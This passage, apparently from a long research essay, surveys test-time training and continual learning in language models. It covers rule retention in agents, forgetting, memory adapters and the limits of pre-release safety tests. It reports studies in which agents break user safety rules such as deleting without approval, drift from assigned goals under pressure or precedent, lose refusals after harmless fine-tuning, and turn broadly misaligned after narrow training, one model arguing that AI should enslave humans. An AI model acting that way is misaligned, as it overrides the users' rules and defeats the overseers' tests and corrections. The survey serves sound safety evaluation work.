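A rule can also fail while its exact words are still in the context. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 scenarios in which a user gives an agent a task with a safety rule, talks about other things, and then asks it to resume the task. For example, the agent might have to tidy an inbox but get approval before deleting anything. Shen and colleagues varied the length of the history and whether the final request restated the rule. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule:

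| | Short history, not restated | Long history, restated | Long history, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

For most models, a long history did little harm when the request restated the rule. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, rarely finished a task safely in any condition. The long histories were only about 6,000 tokens, so they would fit inside TTT-E2E's 8,000-token attention window. Better storage wouldn't have helped much, because the agents needed to connect the rule to the new request.

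The effects of the remedies support the same conclusion. With Qwen3.5-4B, a keyword search that retrieved old messages reduced violations from 31.1% to 16.5%. A system that extracted each rule when the user stated it and placed the relevant rules beside the new request reduced violations to 4.3%. Adding a check that could block forbidden actions lowered the rate to 1.9%.

Chen's agents never broke a rule they could see, even when GLM-5.1 had a history of about 5,900 tokens in one test, which is a little surprising. The two studies used different models, but the requests may also explain the difference in results. Chen's requests called directly for the forbidden action. Many tasks like the inbox one are allowed if the agent takes the right steps first, so the conflict with the rule is easier to miss.

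Benchmarks of conversational memory would also miss this kind of failure. LongMemEval-S, which Wu and colleagues used to test weight updates, asks questions about old chats. Each question prompts the agent to look something up, so an agent could answer them all correctly and still email Marta.

Even a low failure rate matters if the agent acts often. Shen and colleagues prove that if the chance of a violation is at least $\epsilon$ on every occasion, given that the agent has complied so far, then the chance of at least one violation in $n$ occasions is at least

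$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With a 1% chance per email, that comes to 63% after 100 emails.

### Pressure and precedent

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models keep following a standing instruction when something else in the conversation leads them to depart from it. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt (a developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), such as always replying in French. In each round, the researchers replaced one chatbot's message with a test question and used code to score whether the other's answer still followed its own prompt. As the conversation went on, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and began to follow its partner's instead.

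Li and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible for the drift. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. That doesn't prove the drop caused the drift, and these models are now very old.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents on much longer tasks. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio. In one version, its long-term goal was to minimize emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target. Most of the agents, which used models from 2024, were worse at returning to the emissions goal after a longer profit phase. The best one, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed that goal almost perfectly even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens.

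Arike and colleagues tested whether distance caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of replaced replies. Agents seemed to continue whatever pattern their earlier replies had set. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

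Newer models resist direct pressure better but can still continue another model's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps of messages urging them towards the wrong goal. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

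In a version where the goal changed partway through, several models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the stocks they had bought for the old goal. They would have passed a memory test despite this mistake, because they could identify the current goal.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would drop a goal. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers replaced the profit instruction in the system prompt with one asking for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Sonnet when it reasoned before acting. The simulated messages after the switch also contained arguments for profit, so precedent may not be the whole reason for the failures.

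*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still lack a general criterion for telling whether an agent has drifted or adapted sensibly. In the negotiation, the test is whether someone with the authority to change the rule did so.

### What weight updates could do to a rule

A rule stated once is a weak training signal. The buyer's rule is about ten tokens out of 100,000, and In-Place TTT writes them into the weights no more strongly than it writes a greeting. Select-TTT's relevance scores can't help when the relevant request comes later. Layers that learn how strongly to write each token could learn to favour instructions if the outer loop trained on texts where early instructions affect what happens much later.

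Later updates can also overwrite the rule. Zhao and Jones updated their model's memory on six specialist subjects in turn, using 4 million tokens for each, while keeping the slow weights frozen. The model got better at predicting each subject while reading about it, but often lost those gains as it moved on to others. The experiment shows that new material can displace old, although it used far more text than one negotiation would and measured prediction rather than whether the model followed a rule.

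A rule that fades gradually can stop working quite quickly, with no warning in the text. Suppose the model would send an email 88% of the time if it had no rule. That is a score of +2 in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance. If the rule lowers the score by 5, the model sends the email only 5% of the time. It sends the email 38% of the time when half of the rule's effect remains, and 73% of the time when a fifth remains.

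Training could also help by letting the model follow a rule without looking it up. Feng and colleagues prove that updating on a cue and the token that followed it makes that token more likely when the cue reappears. The effect grows with the learning rate and with how closely the model's internal activations match those from the first time. For example, if the model answered several early requests by saying that it would check with legal, updating on those exchanges could make it give the same answer to a similar request, even after the exchanges had left the attention window.

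But training on "never email the supplier before legal approves" with next-token loss teaches the model to predict that sentence, not necessarily to obey it. Applied word by word, the theorem implies that the update makes "the supplier" more likely after "email", which is the opposite of what the buyer wants. In a real network, attention would probably mix "never" into the representation of "email", so the effect might be small. The model would still have to learn to obey the rule from the outer loop or from instruction tuning with the updates running.

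TTT-E2E also trains on its own output, so it would reinforce mistakes too. If the model emails the supplier without approval, the next update could make it more likely to do so again. Some agents already go wrong by following precedents in their context. With weight updates, a precedent could keep influencing the model after its text has left the context window.

### Checking and removing a rule

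If a rule is still in the text, the buyer can easily search for it, read its exact wording and see who gave it. Chen's method can put a lost rule back by adding only about 47 tokens.

The buyer can't read a rule stored in the fast weights, because its effect is spread over numbers that also hold the rest of the negotiation. The buyer can only test the model's behaviour, by asking about the rule or making trial requests, and each trial covers one situation. With TTT-E2E, the model would train on the trials once they filled a chunk, so the buyer would have to run them on a copy of the model.

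Removing the rule is even harder. In-Place TTT adds its updates together, so a developer who had saved the update from the chunk containing the rule could subtract it. But that would also remove what the model had learned from the rest of the chunk. The rule could still have an effect through later updates in higher layers, and through any emails the model wrote while following it. In TTT-E2E, every gradient depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, so subtracting one update leaves its influence on all the later ones.

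The clean solution is to restore the weights from before the buyer stated the rule, then reprocess the nearly 100,000 tokens since then, leaving out the rule. This requires keeping the text that the fast weights were supposed to replace.

Telling the model that the rule no longer applies takes much less computation, but it adds a new write on top of the old one. As with the changed price of bolts, an error-correcting memory could replace the old content if the keys matched closely, while an additive memory would keep both.

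### A test that would settle it

Researchers could combine Shen and colleagues' matched histories with Chen's no-rule condition. They would need three instruction-tuned models with the same training data: one with full attention, one with an 8,000-token sliding window, and one with the same window plus weight updates. The updates should also run during instruction tuning, so the model learns to follow instructions while its weights change.

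Each model would read 100,000 tokens of negotiation and then be asked to email the supplier. Code would record whether the model sent the email, waited for legal, or refused without good reason.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No rule | Measure how often the model waits for legal anyway |
| Rule at token 500 | Test retention from outside the window |
| Rule 4,000 tokens before the request | Test the same rule inside the window |
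| Rule at token 500 and again in the request | Check that the model can follow the rule at all |
| Rule at token 500, later withdrawal by the buyer | Check that the model drops the rule |
| Rule at token 500, later "withdrawal" by the supplier | Check that the model keeps the rule |

The text in between must not mention the rule or show anyone following it, because the attention window would then contain a reminder. A separate version could add examples of someone following the rule to measure their effect.

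The main comparison would be $R$ for the two sliding-window models. If weight updates help retain the rule, the updating model should have a clearly higher $R$ when the rule is outside the window and about the same $R$ when it is inside. The violation rate without the rule has to be fairly high, because otherwise the rule can make little difference. The sliding-window model without updates is a necessary control because some information can travel beyond the window from layer to layer.

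Swapping fast weights between two copies of the updating model would show whether those weights hold the rule. The researchers would run the second copy on the same text, with a harmless sentence of equal length in place of the rule. Just before the request, they would exchange the two copies' fast weights and leave their attention caches unchanged. If the copy that was not given the rule then waited for legal, and the other copy didn't, the rule's effect must have come from the fast weights.

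Researchers could also separate the four abilities by varying the request. Asking another copy to state the rule would test storage. Naming Marta instead of the supplier would test recognition, and adding a midnight deadline would test action under pressure. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 12% and 6% at the 5% significance level, they would need about 350 independent runs per condition, so a few impressive long conversations wouldn't be enough.

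## Can what is learned in one session be kept for later ones?

Most test-time training doesn't keep what is learned in one session, because the fast weights return to their starting values when the text ends. If the buyer in the contract negotiation starts another one with the same supplier a month later, the model will have no record that this supplier opens every concession with a complaint and began last time at €41.35, though both facts would be useful.

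Developers reset the weights partly because the outer loop prepares a model for only one text at a time. It never measures the loss on a second text when the model keeps its updated weights from the first, so updates that help with a novel could make the model worse at contracts without affecting the training loss. Resetting also means that every user starts from the weights the developer tested.

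### What goes wrong without a reset

The best-known danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned earlier. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, trace the problem to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It arises because old and new knowledge share the same weights. A small gradient step on new text changes the loss on old text by about

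$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}.$$

Learning the new text also lowers the loss on the old text if their gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they point in opposing directions. Ordinary training mixes contracts, poems and code, so the gradients from all of them act on the weights together. A model trained only on contracts for a week gets no gradients from poems to counteract changes that make it worse at poems.

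An IBM article sorts the usual remedies into three groups: replaying old data alongside the new, restraining changes to important weights, and adding capacity for new skills. Lin and colleagues object that replay takes more computation as a model gains experience, because there is more old data to rehearse. The most popular way to add capacity is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Training so few numbers limits the damage to what the model already knows, but also limits how much the adapter can learn.

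Users can also interfere with one another. If everyone's conversations update the same weights, bad actors could teach a chatbot to be racist, as Transformer points out, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training. A buyer's price ceiling might also turn up in an answer to a supplier. Giving each user separate weights would prevent this, but it takes a lot of storage. Lee and colleagues estimate that the fast weights of a 3-billion-parameter TTT-E2E model take up 1.29 GB, so a million users would need about 1.3 petabytes. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says people trust fixed weights because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today", and a model that learns separately from each user can't offer that consistency.

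A model that trains on its own output can drift even if no user misleads it. When a model samples text from its own distribution $p$ and trains on it, the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\bigl[\nabla \log p(x)\bigr] = 0.$$

The steps still add random changes, which accumulate without a reset. The drift is faster if the model samples at a low temperature, a common setting that favours likely words. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 it ends 60% of emails with "regards" and 40% with "best wishes". At 0.5, it writes "regards" 69% of the time. If it then learns to match its own emails after each round, the share rises to 84% and then 96%. The same process could entrench a wrong price, although text from users would sometimes correct it.

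### Updating some parts less often

One way to limit forgetting is to let different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, a follow-up to Titans, replace the single MLP in a Transformer block with a chain of MLPs. Each MLP $\ell$ collects gradients over its own chunk of $C_\ell$ tokens and then updates:

$$\theta^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \theta^{(\ell)} - \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(\ell)}; x_t).$$

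An ordinary Transformer is the special case with one MLP that never updates after training.

Suppose three MLPs update every 512, 8,000 and 1 million tokens. During a negotiation of 100,000 tokens, the fastest updates 195 times, the middle one 12 times, and the slowest not at all. The slowest would first update after ten such negotiations. Behrouz and colleagues argue that knowledge the fast MLP has overwritten may survive in a slower one. That knowledge can also return to the fast MLP, because training connects the levels' starting weights. In one version of the design, the faster MLPs return to their starting weights whenever their context ends, so only the slower ones carry anything forward.

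This protects only what the slow MLP stored. A price that appears once contributes five tokens to an update that combines a million, while the supplier's habit of complaining contributes every time it recurs. The slowest level should therefore keep habits better than prices.

The full model, Hope, puts this chain after a version of Titans that also adjusts how it computes its own keys, values and learning rates. For tests of continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues instead converted the MLPs of existing Llama 3 models and trained the models on 15 billion more tokens. In the most relevant test, a model received material on two rare languages, Kalamang and Manchu, and then had to translate both into English. When an ordinary model learned the languages one after the other in its context, it lost nearly everything it had gained from the material. With three extra levels of memory, Hope almost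 matched the ordinary model's results when it learned each language separately. Hope also did best at classifying texts as new categories were gradually added, ahead of in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to important weights.

Two languages are a long way from months of use. Exact recall also remains a weakness. These are needle-test scores, in percent, for models that the same researchers trained from scratch and tested at 16,000 tokens:

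| | Pass-key | Number | UUID | One of several needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | 100 | 78.2 | 24.8 | 14.8 |
| Titans | 100 | 75.4 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Transformer | 79.8 | 94.2 | 40.8 | 61.4 |

The task in the last column is the closest to looking up one price among many, and on it Hope finds about a quarter as many needles as the Transformer. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. They see it as a natural consequence of compression, since a network of limited size has to forget some things to make room for new ones.

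### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduce forgetting by choosing which weights to change. They replaced one MLP in the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of about a million slots, searched much like Zhao and Jones's. Unlike theirs, this table holds slow weights, which pretraining fills with general knowledge, so a new fact should go into slots that the model rarely uses for other knowledge.

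To find them, the method borrows TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of a document. The score of slot $i$ is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1},$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set, and $n_i$ is how many of those also use it. Suppose two slots each receive 1% of a batch's reads. If 900 of 1,000 reference batches use one of them, it scores 0.001. If only nine use the other, it scores 0.046, about 44 times as much. The model then updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

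In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, with 64 paraphrases of each, then measured how much it had forgotten on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. For the same amount of learning, the score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse updates to 500 slots per batch. The sparse method benefited from using a different optimizer, but it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one.

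Sparse updates alone did not prevent heavy forgetting. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a batch used, the model again forgot a great deal. This may help explain why Zhao and Jones's model lost its gains on one subject as it read about others, even though each token changed only eight slots.

The table could also fill up. If every fact took 500 slots of its own, 2,000 facts would use the entire table. Facts can share slots, so the real limit is probably higher, but the experiment stopped at 1,000 facts. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to pretrained models and again finds little forgetting. In its tests, fully fine-tuned models learned less and became much worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

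### Letting the model write its own training data

What a model can later use depends on the text it trains on as well as on which weights change. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that rewrites a passage before learning from it. The model lists some of the passage's implications, trains a LoRA adapter on them, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers use reinforcement learning to improve these lists. They sample five per passage, keep the one that leads to the best answers, and train the model to write more like it.

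They tested Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. These are the percentages of correct answers with the passage removed:

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

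Training on the passage itself barely helped. This matters for test-time training in general because methods such as TTT-E2E also train on the unaltered text. Learning to predict a sentence such as "The supplier opened at €41.35" doesn't necessarily teach a model to answer "What was the first offer?" Training on several restatements of the fact seems to help the model answer more kinds of question.

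SEAL's updates are meant to last, but when Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this. *STABLE* (2025) adds one that tests each proposed update for signs of forgetting and rejects or scales down those that fail.

SEAL also takes a lot of computation to train. Scoring each list takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to fine-tune a model and test it. Training also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which ordinary conversations don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage.

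### Turning a document into a reusable part

Forgetting is much less of a problem if each document gets its own small set of weights. The base model stays frozen, and a server loads the right set when someone needs it. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) train a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce such a set in a single pass. It takes the base model's internal activations on a document $c$ as input and outputs a LoRA adapter $H(c)$.

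The training target is the base model's own behaviour when it has the document in front of it. For a question $x$ and answer $y$, the hypernetwork minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)\bigr),$$

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The model on the left has the document in its context, and the model on the right has only the adapter. Training one adapter per document toward the same target is called context distillation, and it is slow because it needs new gradient steps every time. The hypernetwork learns from millions of examples what those steps would have produced.

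Long documents go through in chunks, each of which adds its own block to the adapter:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k B^{(k)} A^{(k)}.$$

The adapter therefore grows with the document, although it stays much smaller than an attention cache. On SQuAD, Gemma-2-2b with an adapter reached 82.5% of its score when reading the passage directly. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where answers combine facts from long documents, Charakorn and colleagues report these results:

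| Method | Score relative to reading the text | Seconds per document | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.857 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.844 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 | 59.9 |
| Distillation with the actual test question | 0.901 | 40 | 7.8 |

The times exclude training the hypernetwork. The last row shows an upper bound and isn't practical to use, because it requires knowing the question in advance.

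A version trained on texts of at most 256 tokens also retrieved needles almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the base model's context window. But every needle was a four-digit "special magic number", and the hypernetwork had trained on exactly this task. It could learn to look for the sentence containing the number and ignore the rest, which wouldn't work for a contract, where a question could be about any clause.

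Charakorn and colleagues suggest that this method would suit safety prompts and other standing instructions. They didn't test that, but they ran a similar experiment. They put the question into the adapter and left the document in the context, so the model had to act on a request that was no longer in its context. Its output contained 59% of the words in the right answers, compared with 19% for a model given no document. But only 4% of the words it wrote belonged to the answer, so it may often have repeated large parts of the document. A better control would be the same document without any question. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether an adapter could keep the buyer's ban on exclusivity clauses in force.

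The newest work in this line, *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), produces adapters for a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Most of the hypernetwork is independent of the base model, so the researchers could save compute by training it on small models and then attaching it to the large one. Without the document in context, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% for the base model. The documents had at most 4,096 tokens.

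The model received the correct preceding tokens at every step, so the test measures prediction rather than the ability to answer questions. At 84.9% accuracy per token, the model would get all five tokens of a price right about 44% of the time if errors were independent, and numbers are usually harder to predict than ordinary words. Devine and colleagues, who work at a company developing the method, have not yet measured how well it works on real tasks.

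*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) stores a document as a short attention cache instead of an adapter. It freezes the model and uses gradient descent to adjust a small set of keys and values until the model behaves as if it had read the whole text. This changes the hidden state that attention reads, not the weights, but it also compresses text by training on it.

The first attempt trained the cache to predict the document. The model could then reproduce the text perfectly using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it answered other questions poorly. Training the cache on question-and-answer conversations that the model generated about the document worked much better. On texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, this matched the quality of reading the text in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Caches for different documents also worked together without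 further training. Each collection of documents needs a separate training run, which makes sense for a legal archive that people consult every day but not for a single email.

### Weights or notes?

A simpler way to remember the supplier is to write a note. The software around a model can save text in a database and put the relevant parts back into the context later, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. The main options compare roughly as follows:

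| | Notes and retrieval | Adapter or cache per document | Updates to shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Exact wording, if the search finds it | Between about 80% and 100% of the score from reading the text, in the tests above | Weak for facts that appear once |
| Cost | A search and some rereading for each question | Preparation once per document, plus storage | Repeated training, but nothing to reread |
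| Privacy | Access rules for each record | Access rules for each file | One user's information may reach another |
| Deletion | Delete the record | Delete the file | Restore old weights and repeat later training |
| Inspection | Read the note | Test the model's behaviour | Test the model's behaviour |

Deleting part of a document from an adapter can also be simple. If the hypernetwork encoded each chunk separately, as the Internalizer does, removing a chunk's block removes its whole contribution to the sum. Deleting one conversation from shared weights requires repeating the later updates, as removing a rule from the fast weights does, but these updates come from every user.

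Direct comparisons between weight updates and retrieval are hard to interpret. On BABILong, Behrouz and colleagues report that Hope still did well at 10 million tokens, where it beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieval. But as in the Titans tests, they had fine-tuned Hope on the benchmark's tasks and not the Llama model. They note that the performance of small models, including Hope, can drop sharply without fine-tuning.

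Notes have their own weakness, since something has to trigger the search. When the buyer asks the model to write to Marta, a search for "Marta" may not find a rule about "the supplier". An adapter needs no trigger because it affects every word the model writes. This can also be a drawback; for example, Doc-to-LoRA may have learned to treat every question as being about the stored document.

The two approaches can also work together. Charakorn and colleagues found that, on two of the long-document benchmarks, a model with an adapter answered slightly better when it could also read the text. For the supplier's first price, though, a note is probably best, because it takes only a few tokens, gives the exact figure, and lets the buyer correct it.

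### How hard is continual learning?

Researchers use the term continual learning for building on past knowledge over time without losing it. They disagree about how hard it is and whether AI needs it. In a review of the dispute, Transformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who in June 2025 called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

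Others doubt that a solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

People disagree partly about what a solution has to do. If it only has to make last month's facts available, notes and long contexts already meet much of the need. Patel's worry is harder to address with notes, because an employee who improves over six months gains skills as well as facts. Most of the experiments above test knowledge of facts. The main exceptions are Hope's translation test and a small experiment in which SEAL set how to train on visual puzzles. SEAL succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, but the experiment used only eight puzzles, all selected by the researchers as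 solvable by this kind of training.

Douglas's prediction has less than three months left, and the published methods above don't yet fulfil it. In the 2026 work on sparse memory, there is still a trade-off between learning and forgetting, and the Internalizer has only been shown to help a large model predict short documents. Douglas didn't say what would count as "satisfying", and a laboratory may have better unpublished results.

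Products have so far relied on workarounds, such as databases of past chats. The publication Transformer reported in January 2026 that even telling a chatbot it had done well had no effect on its weights. One form of persistent weight change did reach customers when Google's Vertex AI platform let businesses train LoRA adapters for Gemini. The customer decides when to train these adapters and can test the result before anyone uses it, whereas a model that learned from every conversation would change between one user's question and the next.

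## What do tests run before release show about a model that keeps learning?

Before release, developers test what a model can do (its capability) and what it tends to do (its disposition), such as refusing to help someone build a bomb. The results describe the weights on the day of the test. Customers keep using the tested model if its weights stay frozen, but they use it only at the start if the model keeps learning.

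*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this problem holds back continual learning in deployed models more than computing time does. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, red-team reviews (in which testers try to make it misbehave) and outside approvals, all of which refer to one set of weights.

### What a test covers

Let $W_0$ be the released weights and $U$ the rule that updates them. If the weights reset to $W_0$ after each input, the model answers an input $x$ with the weights $U(W_0, x)$, so its behaviour depends only on $W_0$ and $x$, apart from random sampling. Testers who give it a customer's input will therefore see what the customer would see, and tests with long enough inputs can in principle cover everything the model does.

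Many tests would not trigger any weight updates. TTT-E2E takes its first gradient step after about 1,000 tokens, while a safety test is often a one-sentence request, so the model would answer thousands of such requests with its weights still at $W_0$. To find out how it behaves 90,000 tokens into a contract negotiation, testers have to give it a negotiation of that length with updates switched on. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, but the same is true of a frozen model with a long context.

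With persistent updates, session $n$ starts from whatever the earlier sessions left behind:

$$W_n = U(W_{n-1}, x_n).$$

The weights $W_n$ depend on $W_0$ and on every input $x_1, \dots, x_n$ since release, usually including their order. Tests run before release can't include that history because it hasn't happened yet. *Dejavu* (2025), a paper about robots, calls such a model "a moving target whose behavior depends on its entire online training history", and keeps its own robot's weights fixed partly for that reason. Developers can make up histories and test the resulting models, but those histories won't include the one an assistant builds up over six months of dealing with a difficult supplier.

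The number of models to test also depends on whether users share weights. There is one model at any given time if all users update the same weights, although it keeps changing, and one per user if each has separate weights.

### 3,000 trials and 10,000 copies

A developer runs 3,000 independent trials of $W_0$ and sees no failures. The true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero, since the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

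$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is $3/n$.)

This bound holds only for $W_0$, and only for inputs like those in the test. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which only the inputs change. A machine succeeds 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of the time in four kinds of situation. At release, these make up 60%, 20%, 5% and 15% of its work, so it fails 3.8% of the time overall. If the mix shifts to 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, it fails almost 5.8% of the time, even though its success rate in each situation hasn't changed. Frozen models have this problem too, but updates add a second one. Even if the test inputs are perfectly chosen, the results for $W_0$ can't be applied to $W_1$ without some evidence of how far an update can change the model's behaviour.

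Suppose 10,000 users each have their own weights, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting until it no longer meets some requirement, such as refusing at least 99% of dangerous requests. On average, 10 copies will fail. If copies drift independently, the chance that none fails is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%. Checking 100 random copies would find a failing one less than 10% of the time.

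Both calculations use a rate of 0.1%, but the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of copies. If the drifted copies fail on half of all dangerous requests and the others never fail, the average failure rate across all users is 0.05%. That is within the bound from the release test, even though about ten people have one of the drifted copies. Copies also may not drift independently. If thousands of users feed their models the same popular document, the number of drifted copies could be zero or in the thousands.

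### Harmless training can weaken refusals

These calculations assume a rate of drift that nobody has measured. Most of the evidence that updates change safety behaviour comes from ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers train on a chosen dataset and keep the updated weights. That evidence may not apply to the smaller, automatic updates of test-time training.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two now-outdated models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any request. Ten examples with no toxic content, which taught the models to put obedience first, also removed most of their refusals. Even fine-tuning on common instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly made the models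 less safe, but by less.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. A later paper, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), describes a "safe basin", a region of weights in which the model stays safe. Training moves the weights out of this region when the best weights for the new task lie outside it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues instead that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. On this account, refusals are easy both to lose and to recover.

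Some harmless examples may be riskier to train on than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, and studies when this makes it comply with harmful requests too. A model that learned from its users would probably train on many such examples, since people tend to argue when a harmless request is refused.

### Narrow training with broad effects

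Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training data gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as a security class. The work later appeared in Nature as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

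How often misalignment appears depends a lot on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the misalignment rate in the original work was 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models, comparing versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. These were two of the three largest models tested, so the result isn't very reassuring for developers of frontier models.

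The timing is more encouraging. Training lasted about 40 steps of 128 examples each, and on average the models had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can mostly avoid the problem by stopping early. A resetting update might stop early enough by default, but persistent updates have no last step. TTT-E2E would take about 100 steps in a single negotiation of 100,000 tokens. (Those steps differ in size and content from the ones in the experiment, so the comparison doesn't predict that the model would become misaligned.)

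*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical of the phenomenon, finding it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, training could move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. If updates to a deployed model had the same effect, passing a test would be weak evidence of how the model would behave a few days later.

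A test can also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies that developers use in production. All three reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only after particular triggers, including harmless prompts.

### Experiments on test-time training itself

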